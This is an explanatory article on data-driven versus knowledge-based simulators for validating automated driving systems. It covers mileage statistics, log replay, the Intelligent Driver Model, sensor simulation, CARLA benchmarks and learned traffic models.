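# Data-driven versus knowledge-based simulation for validating autonomous driving systems

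## What a driving simulator does and why safety validation needs one

A driving simulator for automated vehicles is software that gives an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human, a virtual road to drive on. The simulator computes what the vehicle's sensors would detect, the driving software outputs steering and braking commands, and the simulator computes what happens next. Developers use simulators to train driving software and to validate it, which means gathering evidence that it is safe enough for public roads. In validation, the driving software is called the policy under test, and the vehicle it drives is called the ego vehicle.

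Engineers can write the virtual world themselves or learn it from recordings. In a hand-built (or knowledge-based) simulator, physics, traffic rules and expert judgement determine how everything behaves. A learned (or data-driven) environment model is a statistical model, usually a neural network, that developers fit to recorded driving. The choice matters because errors in the simulator can make the safety verdict wrong. Engineers may waste time looking for a fault that does not exist if the simulator produces a spurious failure, which is a crash that occurs only in simulation. The simulator can also miss a real crash, and this missed failure can lead to a dangerous system being allowed on the road.

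### Why road miles are not enough

Developers could avoid the whole problem if they could simply drive enough. The standard calculation against this dates from 2016, when Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far automated vehicles would have to go to show that they kill no more often than human drivers do. Suppose the death rate is F per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ, which for a very small F is almost exactly e^(−Fn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F, a developer needs a death-free run so long that a fleet with rate F would manage it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 0.05 gives

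n = −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3 / F

At the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Recent rates are similar. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported 1.19 for 2024 and an estimated 1.10 for 2025 in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*.

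This is the most favourable case, since it assumes a perfect record. By the same reasoning, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, and that showing a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers takes 11 billion if the test is to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Less severe outcomes require far fewer miles because they are more common. The failure-free distance is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

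Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is almost the distance in the calculation, but it does not complete the proof, because the calculation requires miles without a death and Waymo does not report deaths separately. Waymo considers its mileage still too small for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its comparisons with human drivers also leave out freeways, whereas the rate of 1.09 covers all US roads. The road evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse.

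Software updates also make mileage harder to use as evidence. The formula treats every mile as a trial of one system with one fixed failure rate, but Waymo's total pools many software and hardware releases. Miles from an older release are still relevant if the change was small. How relevant they are depends on whether evidence other than mileage shows that the change did not affect behaviour in dangerous situations. In June, Waymo (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was adding roughly 50 million a quarter. At that pace, a single frozen release would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles and more than fifty years to cover 11 billion. Waymo therefore judges each new release by other methods before deployment and uses the road record as a check afterwards.

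Simulated miles cost little and injure nobody. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of miles in simulation, more than any distance given above except the one needed for very fine precision. But a simulated mile can replace a road mile only if dangerous situations arise as often in the simulator as on the road and unfold in the same way. Kalra and Paddock listed virtual testing as one of several supplements to road driving and expected uncertainty to remain even with all of them.

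### The parts of a simulator

A driving simulator has several components, which developers can build in different ways. *From Model-Based to Data-Driven Simulation* (Mütsch, Gremmelmaier and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes realism of content (the road and the objects on it), behaviour (how road users move) and perception (how the scene looks to a sensor). The survey concentrates on the world outside the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle's own motion is a fourth component.

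| Part | What it supplies | Hand-built version | Learned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road layout and scenario | Lanes, signals, weather, who starts where | Surveyed or drawn map with a scripted situation | Scenes from a model trained on real maps and traffic |
| Other road users | Movements of cars, cyclists and pedestrians | Rules for following, yielding and changing lane | Network trained on recorded movements |
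| Vehicle motion | The ego vehicle's response to steering and braking | Equations for mass, tyres and brakes | Model fitted to logged commands and responses |
| Sensor data | Camera images, lidar and radar returns | Rendering from 3D models, as in a video game | Reconstruction of a recorded drive, or generated video |

Not every test needs all four. Some driving software uses one module to detect objects and another to plan a path around them. Engineers can test the planner alone in a program such as SUMO, which simulates vehicles moving over a road network but produces no images. An end-to-end policy, which turns camera images directly into a driving plan, needs new sensor data at every step.

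### Closed loop, open loop and log replay

The parts can also be connected to the policy in different ways, and one small difference in driving is enough to make their results differ. For example, a recording might show a car travelling at 15 metres per second with a van 20 metres behind it. The car's human driver brakes to a stop for a junction, and the van stops behind. If the policy under test replaces that driver and brakes just as hard but two seconds earlier, the car will stop 30 metres short of where it stopped in the recording.

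Open-loop evaluation scores the policy's outputs against a recording that the policy cannot change. The early braking counts as a deviation from the human driver, but the next images the policy receives still come from the recorded car, which had not yet begun to brake.

In log replay, the ego vehicle moves as the policy commands, but the other road users repeat their recorded movements exactly. The van keeps its speed for two seconds too long and drives through the stopped ego vehicle. The simulator registers a rear-end collision that almost any real van driver would have avoided by braking.

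In closed-loop simulation, the policy's actions change what it encounters next, including how the van behaves. Whether a collision follows therefore depends on the model of the van's driver. A sensible model removes the spurious crash, but a model in which every driver reacts immediately could never produce a collision caused by a distracted driver.

Terminology varies. Waymo calls the replaying of recorded data "open-loop simulation" and considers it insufficient because the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the car. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReactSim-Bench* that no traffic model could be more faithful than the recording as long as the ego vehicle repeats the recorded drive exactly. Replay becomes less reliable when the ego vehicle departs from that drive. Zhang and colleagues built 2,636 nine-second scenarios from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives, each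 with one second of recorded history followed by eight seconds of simulation. In each scenario, a planning model drove the ego vehicle along a feasible path that differed from the log, and in 937 of them the main difference was timing, such as slowing down or stopping. Replayed traffic collided with the ego vehicle in 83.46% of all the scenarios. Because they had selected scenarios in which other road users would have to react, this figure doesn't estimate how often replay fails in ordinary driving. It does show that replay is least reliable in close interactions, where reliable results matter most for safety testing.

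Closed-loop runs are slow and expensive, so a cheaper score that predicted their results would be useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for the same driving systems on open-loop and closed-loop tests. The closed-loop results came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the hand-built simulator CARLA. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned and recorded paths predicted the closed-loop score poorly. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would be perfect, and it was not statistically significant. The NAVSIM benchmark checks a four-second plan against replayed traffic for collisions, road departures and progress. Its score predicted the closed-loop score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems.

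Even so, SafeDrive, the system with the best collision record in NAVSIM, fell from third place to fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that the scoring protocol behind these figures counts speed separately, so the cause is less clear than they suggest. The comparison also covered only eight systems and used another simulator as its reference, so it doesn't show that either test agrees with driving on real roads.

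Because of feedback, an error in one part of a simulator can pass through the driving policy and cause a crash. *RECAST* (2026) isolates this effect by testing a fixed planner that drives from camera images. In the tests, another vehicle cut in, approached from the opposite direction or stood facing the planner's vehicle. Only the method of rendering that other vehicle changed between runs, and the planner's results changed with it. A developer who saw only one set of results might have blamed the planner for a fault in the images.

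### Specifying or estimating what happens next

All of these arrangements fit one piece of notation. Let the state s be everything relevant about the scene at one moment (positions, speeds, signals, weather), and let the action a be what the ego vehicle does. The environment is then a probability distribution over what comes next:

p(next state | state, action)

It is a distribution because the same situation can continue in several ways. The van driver may brake now, in half a second or not at all. Researchers usually condition on a stretch of history because a single snapshot does not show who is speeding up. The simulators in ReactSim-Bench receive one second of history. The survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describes one family of learned models as a distribution over future scenes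 given past scenes and the ego vehicle's actions.

A rollout is one simulated run from a starting scene to its end. With o for what the sensors deliver and π for the policy under test, its probability is a product over the time steps t:

p(rollout) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ p(oₜ | sₜ) · π(aₜ | oₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Every factor except π, which belongs to the system under test, describes part of the simulator. The road layout and scenario determine the starting scene s₀, p(o | s) is the sensor model, and the last factor covers the other road users and the ego vehicle's motion. In log replay, the traffic in the last factor does not depend on a, so the van's recorded next position has probability one whatever the ego vehicle does.

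A hand-built simulator specifies these distributions. For example, an engineer writes a rule for how a following driver adjusts speed to the gap ahead. The rule applies in every situation, including ones nobody has recorded, but real drivers may not behave that way. A learned simulator estimates the distributions from recorded examples of a state, an action and the state that followed. It can pick up habits that no engineer would think to write down, and it is most reliable where the recordings are dense. But the recordings mostly show competent drivers, so the model has to extrapolate when the policy under test does something such drivers rarely do. Rahmani and colleagues note a related problem with learned models that generate video, which is that nothing guarantees the generated traffic will respond correctly when someone intervenes in the scene.

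Most real simulators combine knowledge-based and data-driven methods. Engineers tune hand-written traffic rules to measured data, and developers of learned traffic often use ordinary physics to model the ego vehicle's motion. Mütsch and colleagues rank simulators on six levels, from log replay through hand-built 3D worlds to data-driven and then mixed systems, though they note that the boundaries can blur. In 2023 they knew of no simulator at the mixed level, which they defined as having photorealistic learned worlds under precise control. Partial mixtures are now common. For example, *nuPlan-R* (2025) puts learned road users into a planning benchmark whose reactive traffic had followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written rule that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead.

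### Four uses with different demands

How good these distributions have to be depends on what the developer wants from the result.

Finding failures is the least demanding use of a simulator. The simulator must be able to produce dangerous situations, but it doesn't have to produce them at a realistic frequency. In adaptive stress testing, one of the search methods that Rahmani and colleagues describe, an adversarial algorithm looks for reasonably probable disturbances that lead to a crash. Engineers can examine each crash it finds and discard the spurious ones, though this takes time. They can't identify missed failures this way, because the search may have found nothing only because the simulator cannot produce the crash.

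A simulator used to compare two software versions must rank them correctly. A fairly crude simulator can be good enough if its errors affect both versions equally, but an error that favours one version can reverse the ranking. For example, if the new version brakes earlier than the old one, replayed traffic, which does not react to it, will run into it more often, and the more cautious version will look worse.

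Estimating a crash rate requires accurate probabilities, because the rate depends on the summed probability of every rollout that ends in a crash. If the simulator makes sudden cut-ins half as likely as they are on the road, it will produce about half the true number of crashes from cut-ins. Developers can save computing time by simulating dangerous behaviour more often than it occurs and then weighting the results back down, but the weights depend on the same probabilities. Even a long list of discovered crashes does not give a crash rate, so Rahmani and colleagues treat finding failures and estimating risk as separate tasks.

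The last use is to support a safety case, which Waymo describes as a formal explanation of how a developer determines that its system is safe enough to drive on public roads without a human. Simulation results are evidence in that explanation, so the developer also has to show that the simulator is credible across the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the ADS is meant to work. Regulators and standards bodies add further conditions. If the van brakes too late in a hand-built simulator, a reviewer can look up the rule and its parameters and dispute them. A learned model is a neural network with no such rule to inspect, so the developer has to justify it almost entirely by testing how well its behaviour matches real driving.

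## Simulators built from physics and traffic rules

CARLA, the standard hand-built simulator in driving research, is an open-source program in which a car drives through a virtual town. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced it in *CARLA* (2017) and built it on Unreal Engine, which game studios use to draw and animate 3D worlds. A server program runs the town, and the driving software connects to it as a client.

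### Map and scenario

A simulated drive starts with a map of lanes, junctions and signals. According to *A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (2021), CARLA reads maps in OpenDRIVE, a standard format for describing roads. Artists made 40 buildings, 16 vehicles and 50 pedestrians for CARLA's first release. The team then laid out the roads, placed houses, plants and signs by hand, and marked where cars and people could appear. The first two towns had a combined 4.3 kilometres of road. Town 13, added in 2023, covers 100 square kilometres.

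The developer also has to specify what happens on the map. Engineers describe scenarios at four levels of detail. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) traces these levels to the PEGASUS research project. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, such as "a car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle". An abstract scenario expresses this in a formal language that a computer can process. A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, for example a gap of 5 to 40 metres at the moment of the cut-in. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every quantity, so the simulator can run it. The ranges depend heavily on expert judgement. If the engineer sets the smallest gap at 10 metres, no test will include a cut-in at 5 metres, however many tests the simulator runs.

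### Rules for other road users

CARLA's built-in traffic follows a fixed procedure, described in the documentation of its *Traffic Manager*. At every step, the program plans a short path for each car. It extends a box along that path to find possible collisions, then checks for traffic lights, stop signs and priority at junctions. A PID controller, a standard feedback formula that reduces the difference between actual and target values, then computes the steering, throttle and brakes. In the original version of CARLA, pedestrians followed a map that favoured pavements and crossings over the roadway, so they mostly kept to the pavement but could cross anywhere.

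Other simulators use a formula for how hard a driver accelerates or brakes. The best known is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which SUMO also offers. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing presented it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000) to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. A car travelling at speed v, at a distance s behind the next car and closing on it at speed Δv, accelerates at

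dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

where the desired gap s\* is

s\* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

The term (v/v₀)^δ reduces the acceleration as the car approaches the driver's desired speed. The term (s\*/s)² makes the car brake when the actual gap is too small. The table explains the parameters, and its last column shows the values that Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, fitted to three recorded drives.

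| Parameter | Meaning | Worked example | Three fitted drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Desired speed on an empty road | 30 m/s | 69.9, 69.9, 16.1 |
| T | Headway, the time gap to the car ahead | 1.5 s | 1.12, 1.43, 1.30 |
| s₀ | Minimum gap in standing traffic | 2 m | 2.33, 2.82, 1.52 |
| a | Maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² | 1.23, 0.98, 1.56 |
| b | Comfortable braking | 1.5 m/s² | 3.20, 0.99, 0.63 |
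| δ | How late the acceleration fades near v₀ | 4 | 4 (fixed) |

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 15 m/s. The closing speed is 5 m/s, so

s\* = 2 + 20 × 1.5 + (20 × 5) / (2√(1 × 1.5)) = 2 + 30 + 40.8 = 72.8 m

dv/dt = 1 × [1 − (20/30)⁴ − (72.8/30)²] = 1 − 0.20 − 5.89 ≈ −5.1 m/s²

The car brakes at more than three times the comfortable rate. Most of this braking is due to the closing speed. If both cars were travelling at 20 m/s, the same gap would produce braking of only 0.3 m/s². The simulator applies the result for one short step and then recalculates. After a tenth of a second, the closing speed has fallen to 4.5 m/s and the formula gives −4.3 m/s².

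This braking is much harder than the situation requires. If the leading car keeps its speed, steady braking of about 0.4 m/s² would be just enough to avoid a collision. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists exaggerated braking among the model's known faults. In a safety test, this fault can hide a dangerous manoeuvre. An ego vehicle that pulls out too close in front of another car may avoid a crash only because the simulated driver brakes sooner and harder than a person would.

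Treiber and colleagues designed the IDM to brake harder than necessary in emergencies. A car travelling at speed v toward a stationary obstacle at distance s must brake at a rate of at least v²/(2s) to stop in time. At high speeds, the model's braking rate is roughly the square of that required rate divided by the comfortable rate, b. If the required rate is below b, the car at first brakes more gently than it needs to. If it is above b, the car brakes harder than it needs to until the situation is under control. This makes the model collision-free, which is convenient for studying traffic jams. Zhou and colleagues conclude that collision-free models, including the IDM, are therefore unsuitable for evaluating driving safety. Their conclusion is most convincing for crashes that the simulated driver could cause or fail to prevent, since the ego vehicle can still hit an IDM car through its own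 mistake.

The model also avoids collisions only if the car can brake as hard as the formula requires. With a gap of 5 metres in the example above, the formula gives an acceleration of −211 m/s², more than twenty times gravitational acceleration. For realistic results, the developer has to limit braking to what tyres can achieve, and the chosen limit helps determine which close cut-ins end in a crash.

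### Fitting the rules to recorded drivers

Engineers can choose the IDM's parameters by judgement or fit them to data. Kesting and Treiber fitted them to three recordings, each 250 to 400 seconds long, from a car with a forward radar in afternoon traffic in Stuttgart in 1995. In each simulation, the following car started with the recorded speed and gap, then followed a lead car that moved as recorded. They compared the simulated gap with the real one throughout the drive and reduced the difference using a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of parameters, combines the best ones and randomly changes them.

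Even after fitting, the simulated gap differed from the recorded one by 11% to 29%. Kesting and Treiber attribute much of this difference to drivers changing their behavior during a drive, which a model with fixed parameters cannot reproduce. Adding a reaction time barely improved the fit, and they suggest that drivers compensate for their delay by anticipating what will happen.

For two of the drives, the fitted desired speed was about 70 m/s (250 km/h), the highest value the researchers allowed. Neither driver had reached an open stretch of road, so the data contained no information about desired speed and almost any high value fitted equally well. Using that value to simulate an empty road would produce unrealistically fast traffic.

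More recent projects use recordings to model a range of drivers. *Charging While Driving Lanes* (2025) fits the IDM to recordings from a Chicago motorway and represents parameters such as headway as probability distributions. *IntersectionZoo* (2024) derives a range of driving styles, including aggressive ones, from drone recordings of city roads, and notes that driving habits differ between regions. A fitted IDM is partly data-driven because its parameters come from recordings, but its formula is still written by engineers. A learned traffic model takes far more of its behaviour from the recordings.

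Rule-based driver models can also set the standard that an ADS has to meet. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes how UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, uses models of a "careful and competent" driver. One of them has a fixed reaction time, and its developers took the parameters from emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers. Engineers simulate many cut-ins and sudden stops to find out which collisions this driver would avoid, and then test whether the ADS avoids them too. Consistent, skilled driving is desirable in a reference driver, but surrounding traffic that drove this way would lack the mistakes that an ADS has to cope with.

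### Vehicle motion

The simulator also has to turn the ego vehicle's commands into movement. The simplest common method is the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. If x and y are the position of the rear axle, θ the direction in which the car points, L the distance between the axles and φ the steering angle of the front wheel, then

dx/dt = v cos θ,  dy/dt = v sin θ,  dθ/dt = (v/L) tan φ

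A car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase and its front wheels turned by 5 degrees follows a circle with a radius of 32 metres. At 10 m/s, this requires a sideways acceleration of 3.1 m/s², which ordinary tyres can easily provide. At 20 m/s, it requires 12.5 m/s². A normal car would slide, because even good tyres on dry asphalt provide only about 10 m/s². The equations do not model tyre grip, so the simulated car continues around the same circle.

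The bicycle model is therefore adequate for calm driving but not for emergency swerves. More detailed models calculate the force on each tyre and how weight shifts as the car brakes or turns. CARLA uses its game engine's vehicle physics, which in later versions includes wheel friction, suspension and the car's centre of mass.

### Camera images and lidar

To produce a camera image, the graphics engine places a virtual camera on the car and calculates the colour of each pixel from the shapes, materials and lights in the scene. The first CARLA release offered 18 combinations of weather and lighting. Because the simulator stores the identity and position of every object, it can also label each pixel exactly, for example with its distance from the camera or whether it belongs to a pedestrian. Engineers can give a planner the exact object positions to test whether a crash still happens without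 perception errors.

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. CARLA simulates it by ray-casting, which means following a straight line from the sensor in each laser's direction until it hits a surface. The distance to that surface gives one point in the scan. A perfect scan would be unrealistic, so engineers add defects. *What is a LiDAR?*, a guide to the Unity game engine's sensor tools, describes adding a random error to each coordinate of a point. By default, CARLA's *LidarDescription* source code sets the signal loss in air to 0.004 per metre, which leaves about 67% of the signal after 100 metres. It also sets the general drop-off rate, the share of points discarded at random, to 45%. Real losses depend on the sensor, the surface and the weather, so a developer has to adjust these numbers to match the actual device. Radar is harder to simulate because its signals often bounce between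 several surfaces before they return.

### Advantages of explicit assumptions

A reviewer who doubts the lidar's 45% or the IDM's headway can change the number and rerun the test. The numbers may still be wrong, but disagreements about them are specific enough to resolve with measurements.

A hand-built simulator can also repeat a run exactly if the developer controls its random numbers. CARLA has offered deterministic traffic since version 0.9.11, released in December 2020. Exact repetition lets an engineer fix a fault and test the new software in the situation that exposed it. The driving software must also be repeatable, but often is not, because small timing differences between its modules can change its decisions.

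Repetition lets researchers change one thing at a time. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a CARLA benchmark, does this with 100 pairs of short routes in Town 13. One route in each pair uses a standard CARLA situation. The other keeps the same location and traffic but changes one aspect of the situation, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The changes cover 17 new types of scenario. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes.

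At a construction site, one planner's score fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones, although the simulator was giving it the exact positions of the remaining objects. The four strongest models dropped from nearly perfect scores to zero when a wall blocked the road, in most cases with a picture of a road printed on it. One of the four had lidar, which a printed picture does not affect. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's exact data lost only 1.8% of its success rate, so the changed routes were not impossible. Each changed route differed from its original in only one respect, so the researchers could attribute the failures to that change.

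Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. Whether it is necessary is debatable for a system trained on real images, which might fail in CARLA simply because the graphics look unfamiliar. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also uses CARLA, running traffic in six of its towns to study how well tests cover possible driving situations.

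Physics also remains valid in situations that nobody has recorded. Under full braking from 20 m/s, a car needs about 25 metres to stop on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and about 204 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. The same equation gives both distances if the friction coefficient is right, so the developer doesn't need a recording of an emergency stop on ice. Rules for human behaviour, such as the IDM, are not based on laws of nature.

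### Regular drivers, artificial images and missing objects

In the standard IDM, two drivers with the same parameters always react identically to the same situation. They have no reaction time and never misjudge a distance. Zhou and colleagues describe variants that add delays, errors and random behaviour, and Wang, Guo and colleagues discuss cognitive models that simulate inattention. Each addition brings more parameters to set. CARLA's *Traffic manager* tutorial, for example, gives each car a random chance, between 0 and 50%, of ignoring traffic lights. Invented percentages like these are good enough for finding failures, but a crash-rate estimate would need measured ones.

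Because simulated images are artificial, a perception network trained on real streets can perform worse or better in simulation than on the road. It may miss a rendered pedestrian it would have recognised in reality, or easily detect a clean, well-lit figure when it would have missed a real person in a dark coat. Mütsch and colleagues report that many hand-built simulators severely lack photorealism, and that their small collections of hand-made objects do not match the variety of real streets. Graphics have improved, and CARLA released a version based on Unreal Engine 5.5 in December 2024. Developers have also begun to add learned components. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (2025) announced connections to two NVIDIA tools, one that restyles CARLA's video and another that displays scenes reconstructed from real sensor data.

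Building scenes takes a lot of work. *CARJAN* (2025) describes writing CARLA scenarios in code as cumbersome and error-prone, and says small mistakes can shut down the simulator without a clear explanation. Some of the work is now automatic, though people still have to decide which situations to build. *CARLA 0.9.15 Release* (2023) introduced tools that generate maps and buildings, and Fail2Drive includes software that lets users change scenarios without editing their code.

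The people who build these simulators can also leave things out without noticing. CARLA gained support for left-hand traffic and a model of a wheelchair user only in September 2025, almost eight years after its first paper. Until then, a developer using its standard objects could not test whether a perception system mistook a wheelchair user for a cyclist. The Fail2Drive team had to add 17 animals. In the original CARLA, a pedestrian hit by a car soon disappeared and a new one appeared elsewhere, so the simulator never tested how driving software responded to an injured person lying in the road. Such omissions are harder to find than a wrong parameter because the code contains no number for a reviewer to question.

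### An early comparison with a test track

Repeating a test with a real car shows whether these weaknesses affect the result. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They recreated part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, from lidar scans and photographs, and loaded it into the LGSVL Simulator, a program similar to CARLA. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from January 2019, so the results do not describe current software.

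The researchers tested one scenario, in which the car turned right while a pedestrian crossed the road, stopped and then continued. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping and how long the pause lasted. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The car's front bumper was 2.1 metres from its centre, so a pedestrian directly ahead had to be within about 0.4 metres of the bumper for the run to count as unsafe. Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2% were unsafe.

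They selected seven cases for the track, where a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Two cases had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but close to unsafe ones, and two had been clearly safe. The team did 23 runs in total, including repeats.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Same result on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

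The car hit the dummy in one of the five unsafe runs. Only one case that was safe in simulation became unsafe on the track, and it was one of the three borderline cases. The car stayed 5.85 metres away in simulation but came within 1.94 metres in one track run.

The simulator was clearly useful for finding dangerous situations, since only 2% of cases were unsafe in simulation and picking at random would have produced few of them. But the percentages are too uncertain to serve as general error rates. With eight runs, the true share of unsafe results that are correct could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%, and all eight runs came from just two cases. Even if 93.3% of all the cases that were safe in simulation were really safe, the simulator would have missed about 85 dangerous cases and correctly identified only about 16. The real number of misses was probably much lower, because the researchers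 deliberately chose borderline cases, and all five runs of the clearly safe cases remained safe.

Some of the disagreement came from the track, where the team had to start the dummy by hand. One case produced minimum distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five runs. To reduce this effect, the team measured what happened in four track runs and simulated each of those runs five times. The largest gaps between the real and simulated paths were still 5 to 11 metres or seconds. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not fully account for a slight uphill slope. The repeated simulations also differed from each other. The simulator was deterministic, so this variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

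The track runs also showed why the car behaved unsafely. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it switched between giving way and trying to pass, and in the fifth it wrongly predicted that the dummy would walk around the car. Eight people spent half a day preparing the tests and another half day carrying out about 25 runs.

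## Learning how other road users behave from recorded traffic

Log replay fails when the ego vehicle departs from the recorded drive, because the recorded drivers cannot react. To fix this, developers train a neural network on the recordings to predict what a road user is likely to do next, given the road and what everyone nearby has just done. This learned traffic model can then predict behavior in situations that nobody recorded.

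The network's inputs are usually a map, the state of the traffic lights and a second or so of recent movement for every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, which researchers call agents. Its output is a probability distribution over each agent's next movement. If a van is following a car that has begun to brake, the network might give a 70% chance that the van brakes hard, 25% that it slows gently and 5% that it keeps its speed. The simulator picks one of these movements at random using these probabilities and does the same for the other agents, while the policy under test moves the ego vehicle. The new positions become the input for the next step. If the developer repeats the simulation many times, the van will brake too late in a few runs.

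### Training by imitation and the build-up of errors

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is a common source of examples. According to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), it contains more than 480,000 scenes of 9 seconds each, or about 1,200 hours of traffic.

The simplest training method is behaviour cloning, which Rahmani and colleagues describe as ordinary supervised learning. The developer splits the recordings into N pairs, each consisting of a situation s and the movement a that the driver made next. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the average loss:

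L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log p_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

If the network gave the recorded movement a probability of 0.5, that example adds 0.69 to the sum, compared with 3.0 at a probability of 0.05. The network therefore learns any regularity that helps it assign a higher probability to the recorded movements, such as how closely people follow or when they give way to a cyclist.

The network trains only on situations from real drives, but during a rollout the situations come from its own earlier predictions, and small errors build up. Suppose a simulated car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 15 m/s in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, and its heading is off by 1 degree. It will cross the lane line after 3.2 seconds. A person would correct the drift well before that, but the network may not, because people rarely drift so far and the recordings therefore contain few examples of a recovery. *Controllable Sim Agents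 with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Its model fell behind the best ones mainly because its agents collided and left the road more often over eight-second rollouts.

One remedy is to train the network on situations that its own mistakes create. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called CAT-K, in which the network generates several likely movements and the training program continues from the one closest to what the real driver did. The network then learns from positions that are slightly wrong but still close enough to the recording for the recording to be a useful guide.

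### Next-token and diffusion models

Many leading traffic models generate movement the way language models generate text, by choosing the next item from a fixed vocabulary. In SMART, the model on which CAT-K and several others build, each item is a short path segment covering half a second of movement. A segment might go straight at a steady speed or curve slightly left while slowing. The network gives every segment a probability, the simulator draws one for each agent, and the process repeats.

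A diffusion model instead starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a plausible plan remains. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) uses this method to generate the accelerations and turning rates of all agents together, which makes it easier to keep two cars from choosing the same gap. Developers can also guide the process towards a particular situation without retraining the model.

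In both designs, the length of a step limits how quickly traffic can react. A car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres in one of SMART's half-second segments. AutoWorld replans once per simulated second, during which the same car travels 20 metres. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that half-second segments may make traffic less responsive when things change quickly. In a test of close cut-ins, the step length becomes part of the simulated driver's reaction time, although it isn't based on real reaction times.

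Most of these models also receive only boxes for the agents and lines for the map. A driver who slows down near a blind junction may be responding to a wall that is missing from both. AutoWorld (Pourkeshavarz et al.) therefore adds a second network, which predicts what lidar would detect over the next few seconds. In scenes from the nuPlan dataset where many road users were out of the recording vehicle's sight, a comparable model without lidar had a collision rate of 58.01%. Adding the lidar measurements directly to that model reduced the rate to 42.68%, and AutoWorld reduced it to 14.63%, which is still far higher than in real traffic.

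### NeuralNDE and real crash statistics

Learned traffic produces so many collisions that it cannot be used to estimate a crash rate without correction. In *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* (2023), Yan, Zou and colleagues presented NeuralNDE, an early system that tried to correct this. They trained it on vehicle paths from a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and had records of the real crashes there for comparison.

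NeuralNDE uses a neural network to predict every vehicle's next movements, and its designers added a safety correction to these predictions. A component called the conflict critic checks whether the predicted movements would lead to a collision. It lets a small share of the predicted collisions go ahead. For the rest, a separately trained safety mapping network replaces the dangerous movements with similar safe ones.

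The simulated roundabout came close to the real one in its crash rate, the types and severity of crashes, and its near misses, measured partly by the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. The agreement on crash rate is weaker evidence because the researchers had used real crash frequencies to decide how many predicted collisions to allow. The near misses are a better test, since no single setting determined them in the same way. To repeat this elsewhere, a developer would need crash records for the new location, and a single junction may have only a few crashes a year.

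### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

Most researchers now compare traffic models on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark of everyday driving. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, entrants receive a map and one second of movement for each scene, and submit 32 simulations of the next eight seconds. Waymo measures how probable the recorded outcome is among the simulated ones, because it has only one recording of each scene and so can't compare the simulated and real distributions directly.

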